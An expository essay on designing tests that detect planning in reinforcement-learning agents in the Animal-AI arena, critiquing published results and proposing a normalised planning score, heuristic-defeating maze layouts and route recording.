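A hidden performance measure shows whether an agent did what the designer wanted, but the agent can do that without planning if a simple rule earns almost as much as planning. Published results from the Animal-AI arena have this weakness.

### Ten fruits under a tree

In one experiment, Voudouris and colleagues put a tree in the middle of the arena. The tree dropped ten yellow fruits, and the agent had to collect them all before time ran out. They trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 for a million steps each, then ran both for 100 episodes alongside a random agent and a hand-written one. The hand-written agent sends out 45 beams across the 60 degrees in front of it and heads for food they hit. If it gets stuck, it moves forwards while turning left or right at random.

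PPO, Dreamer-v3 and the hand-written agent all beat the random agent. PPO scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Voudouris and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence of efficient foraging and note that an agent maximises its reward by finding the shortest path between the fruits.

The path hardly affects the score, though. The maximum is 22 points before the time penalty, which adds up to at most 1 point over a whole episode. If two agents both collect every fruit, their scores differ by less than 1 point, even if one worked out the shortest route and the other walked to whatever it saw next, so the score can't be used to tell which of these Dreamer-v3 did.

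### The 900-task Testbed

The Animal-AI Testbed is much broader, with 300 tasks in ten levels that range from finding food in an open arena to using objects as tools. Each task comes in three variants. Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 for 25 million steps and worked out where each agent would have ranked among the 64 in the 2019 competition. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th, the hand-written agent 27th, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st.

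Children aged 6 to 10 did much better. Fifty-nine of them played 40 of the tasks, and their odds of passing a task were about 47 times those of the random agent. That ratio was about 22 for each of the two best competition entries, 6.5 for Dreamer-v3 and 6.2 for the hand-written agent. An earlier paper, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022), compared 52 children with 30 competition entries. The two groups performed similarly on basic navigation and both did poorly with tools, but the children were better at taking detours and keeping track of hidden objects.

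Dreamer-v3's rank probably overstates its ability relative to the competition entrants. It had trained on one variant of every task, and the test included those variants, whereas the entrants had never seen the tasks. PPO's low rank is also weak evidence about model-free agents in general, because the two best entries were customised versions of PPO with their own training programmes.

A level may also not measure what its name suggests. The Internal Modelling level repeats simpler tasks but turns the lights off at intervals, so that the agent has to keep track of things it can't see. The hand-written agent did well on it, perhaps because it could head for the food again when the lights came back.

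### Tests that involve waiting

Voudouris and colleagues introduced decaying and ripening goals in the same paper, but designed none of their three experiments around these goals. No published study appears to have tested agents on them.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena on the same 40 tasks as the children. None of the tasks used changing goals. The models passed some tasks in the first two levels and very few in the later ones, and the children did better throughout. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

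Their set-up would need changes to work with decaying and ripening goals. The models wrote short scripts from three commands (go, turn and think). There was no command to wait, so a model would have had to pass the time by turning on the spot. The models also saw only one image after each script, however many steps it had taken, and had at most 30 scripts per episode, so a model could easily lose track of how long a goal had been ripening.

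The arena task closest to a ripening goal comes from *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a version of Animal-AI in which the agent has limbs. A small green food lies in front of the agent, while a larger yellow one sits on a pillar that slowly descends. The agent should wait for the yellow food and eat it before the green. Because the right order stays the same when the delay varies, an agent could pass without planning by learning to always eat yellow food first.

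Two recent benchmarks test language models on delayed gratification without an arena. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) runs minute by minute with several agents. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a model chooses at each step between a smaller reward now and a larger one that is certain to arrive later. A model could presumably do well on the second benchmark by always waiting, so a test of planning also needs cases in which waiting is a mistake.

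### A planning score

The three-goal maze offers a way to measure how much an agent gains by planning. The best order earns 24.8 points, the simple greedy agent earns 21.6, and an agent that walks straight to the goals in a random order earns 17.5 on average. A planning score can be defined as

planning score = (agent − greedy) / (best − greedy)

An agent that matches the best order scores 1, and one that matches the greedy agent scores 0. The random order scores about −1.3. Dividing the agent's total by the best possible total would give the greedy agent 87%, a high score for an agent that doesn't look ahead at all.

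In this maze, the simple rule of going first to whichever goal is losing value fastest also earns 24.8 points, so the formula gives it a perfect planning score. The designer needs a maze in which that rule fails too.

Suppose the arms and goal R stay the same, but A starts at 20 and loses 2 per step, and B starts at 22 and loses 10 per step until it is worthless. B is worth only 2 points by the time the agent can reach it, and going there first delays A by four steps, which lowers A's value by 8 points. The best plan is to collect A at step 2 for 16 points, skip B, and collect R at step 10 for another 10. The table compares this maze with the original.

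| Agent | Original maze | Planning score | New maze | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 24.8 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| Fastest-falling goal first | 24.8 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Greedy, by current value | 21.6 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Greedy, by value on arrival | 15.6 | −1.9 | 22 | 0.3 |
| Random order | 17.5 | −1.3 | 14.7 | −0.9 |

None of the simple rules finds the best plan in the new maze. An agent could still find it by comparing how many points each goal would lose during a four-step detour, but that requires predicting values several steps ahead.

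The strongest simple rule in the new maze earns 22, so a stricter planning score would use 22 as its baseline instead of the greedy agent's 20. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (2026) also uses a strong baseline, in a simulated foraging task. Its model-free agent always has the best settings that such an agent could learn, so a more elaborate agent can't score higher just because the model-free one trained badly. The upper comparison is an agent that knows each patch's type and rates and leaves at the optimal time.

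### Choosing the layouts

A designer can generate thousands of small mazes with random rates and arm lengths, compute the best plan for each, and keep the mazes where that plan beats every simple rule by a wide margin. The margin over the greedy rule matters because it is the denominator of the planning score. In the original maze, losing 1 point by chance lowers the planning score by about 0.3. If the margin were only 0.2 points, the same loss would lower the score by 5.

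For the same reason, it is better to add points across mazes before dividing. Suppose an agent finds the best plan in a maze with a gap of 3.2, then falls 1 point short of greedy in a maze with a gap of 0.2. Its two planning scores are 1 and −5, which average −2. Adding the points first gives 2.2 / 3.4, or about 0.65, which is a fairer summary.

The test should also include some mazes in which the greedy order is correct. Otherwise an agent could learn another simple rule, which is to avoid the most valuable goal. In these mazes the greedy total equals the best possible total, so there is no gap to divide by, and the designer has to report the scores separately, as a share of the best possible total.

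Positions and colours also need to vary. An agent that always takes the left arm first, then the middle one, has a one in six chance of choosing the best order in a given maze. If the designer shuffles the goals independently in ten mazes that each have a single best order, the agent's chance of choosing the best order in all ten is about 1 in 60 million. Animal-AI includes a tool that generates such variations, including changes of colour that shouldn't affect performance.

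### Changing the rates after training

If the test mazes come from the same distribution as the training mazes, an agent may succeed by using a pattern that happens to hold in both. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* argues that test tasks should therefore relate to the training tasks in ways the agent's developers can't predict. With decaying rewards, the designer could train on many decay rates but hold back certain combinations of goal value and decay rate for the test, such as a valuable goal that becomes worthless almost at once.

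Animal psychologists have used a similar test. *Caching for the Future* (2026) summarises experiments by Nicola Clayton and colleagues with western scrub jays, which hide both worms and peanuts. When the birds learned, after hiding their food, that one type decayed faster than expected, they changed which food they went back for without first having to hide any again. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* presents neural networks that behave like the birds, and says it is unclear whether simple associative learning could explain the behaviour.

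The agent needs a way to find out the new rates before it chooses. Animal-AI lets an experimenter freeze the agent at the start of an episode while the rest of the arena keeps running, so the agent could watch the goals change before its first move. The designer must then compute the best plan from the goals' values when the freeze ends.

The experimenter can also blank the agent's view by switching off the lights for chosen intervals, and can run each maze twice, once with the lights on and once with them off after the freeze. An agent that does well only with the lights on can presumably choose a good order but can't keep track of values it no longer sees. If the agent fails in both versions, memory is not the only problem.

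An agent may also fail because it lacks some ability other than planning. Mecattaf and colleagues point out that steering the agent could be so hard for a language model that it hides the ability a task is meant to test. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn more broadly, in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, that tests designed for people can make an AI system look more or less capable than it is. So the designer should first check that the agent can reach a single goal, and that it chooses the more valuable of two goals at equal distances.

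### Recording the route

A total score reflects both the agent's choice of plan and how well it carries out that plan. Suppose an agent follows the best order in the original maze but starts three steps late. It collects 3 from B, 8.2 from A and 10 from R, for a total of 21.2, which gives it a planning score of −0.1. An observer who saw only this score would conclude that the agent plans no better than a greedy one.

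Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that understanding agents takes more than comparing their reward curves. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI agents, likewise proposes examining an agent's actions, context and strategy as well as its results. In Animal-AI, researchers can record the agent's position and reward at every step, then work out the order in which it visited the goals and how long it waited at each. They can then calculate how much reward the same plan would have earned if the agent had walked perfectly. The late agent above would get a planning score of 1, and the difference between its two scores would measure how much its slow start lowered its score.

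Waiting times matter because the same order of goals can be part of a good plan or a bad one. In the new maze, an agent that goes from A to R arrives at step 6. It finishes with 22 if it collects R immediately and 26 if it waits four steps. It can also earn 26 by walking to the worthless goal B in the meantime. The designer should accept both 26-point plans, because the detour doesn't lower the score even though it looks like a mistake.

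The best plan also depends on how fast the agent moves. If an agent moved at a third of the speed in the original maze, it would reach its goals at steps 6, 18 and 30. It should then visit A first, for a total of 18.8, because starting with B would earn at most 18.4. In Animal-AI, turning round on the spot takes 30 steps. A designer who moves the maze into the arena should therefore measure how long the trained agent takes to travel between goals, and use those times to compute the best plan.

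### Discounting and hidden measures

The plan that the test counts as best must also maximise the return the agent was trained on. In the original maze, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 maximises its return by following the greedy order, so it would score 0 even if it planned perfectly. In the new maze, an agent with a discount factor below 0.9 should collect R before it is fully ripe. The designer can avoid this mismatch by choosing a high enough discount factor before training, or by computing the best and greedy scores with the agent's own discount factor.

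The planning score works best as a performance measure hidden from the agent. The agent trains on ordinary rewards, and the designer later calculates the score from the goals it collected, excluding time penalties and shaping bonuses. Animal-AI lets the experimenter set a pass mark for each episode. In the new maze, a pass mark of 24 before time penalties would be midway between the scores of the best plan and the strongest simple rule.

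The test layouts have to stay hidden as well. The organisers of the 2019 competition kept the Testbed secret until the entries were in, but it is now public. Dreamer-v3's training shows how easily test tasks can become training material. A maze generator helps because the designer can produce new layouts for every test.

### Islands, boats and rough seas

An experiment with people shows how a designer can look for planning in individual choices, even when planning hardly changes the total reward. Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, gave participants 30 minutes to collect coins on three islands, and analysed the choices of 127 of them. Each island had a treasure chest that worked as a patch. Every harvest took three seconds and yielded, on average, 88% of the one before. The chest refilled when the participant left, but each island's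 starting reward drifted between 5 and 25 coins, so the best island changed over time.

On leaving an island, the participant chose between two boats. Each boat usually sailed to one island, but in 20% of crossings rough seas diverted it to the other boat's destination. These diversions help show whether a participant is planning. Suppose someone on the purple island takes the boat for the red island, is diverted to the green one, and finds it rich. The next time they leave purple, they will take the boat for green if they use a model of the routes, but the boat for red again if they simply repeat the choice that led to reward.

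The participants' choices were partly model-free and partly model-based. After an ordinary crossing to an island with a high starting reward, they were more likely to choose the boat that would take them back there. After a diversion, a high reward made no difference to their choice on average. Zalabak and colleagues fitted a model with a weight that runs from 0 for purely model-free choices to 1 for purely model-based ones, and the average weight was 0.52.

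Planning also affected when people left. Under the marginal value theorem, leaving depends on how the next harvest compares with the average reward, but participants also left sooner when they had recently found the other two islands rich. This effect was stronger in people whose boat choices were more model-based. The link was modest, but it also appeared in a second group of participants.

Zalabak and colleagues then simulated agents and found that fully model-based ones always earned more than fully model-free ones, but only slightly. One reason is that a planner can't be sure of reaching the island it chooses. If the other two islands start at 20 and 10 coins, the right boat leads to an average starting reward of 18, compared with 15 for a random choice of boat. A model-free agent also chooses better than at random, because most crossings go as expected and shift its preferences in the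 right direction. Total coins would therefore be a poor measure of planning in this task, but the choices after diversions are informative.

Researchers could run the same test on a trained agent and record thousands of diversions instead of the handful that a person meets in half an hour. They would have to change the boats' routes in every episode, because an agent trained for a long time on fixed routes could learn a direct habit of taking a certain boat after seeing that a certain island is rich. They should also check before the test that the agent knows the current routes. The human participants had to pick the correct boat ten times in a row before they could start.

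An artificial agent may also have less reason to plan than a person does. Zalabak and colleagues suggest that their participants planned for so little gain partly because planning is generally useful in everyday life. An agent trained only on this task has no such experience, and the small difference in reward may be too weak for it to learn to plan at all. A designer who wants to find planning in a trained agent therefore needs planning to earn much more reward than simple rules do, during training as well as in the test.
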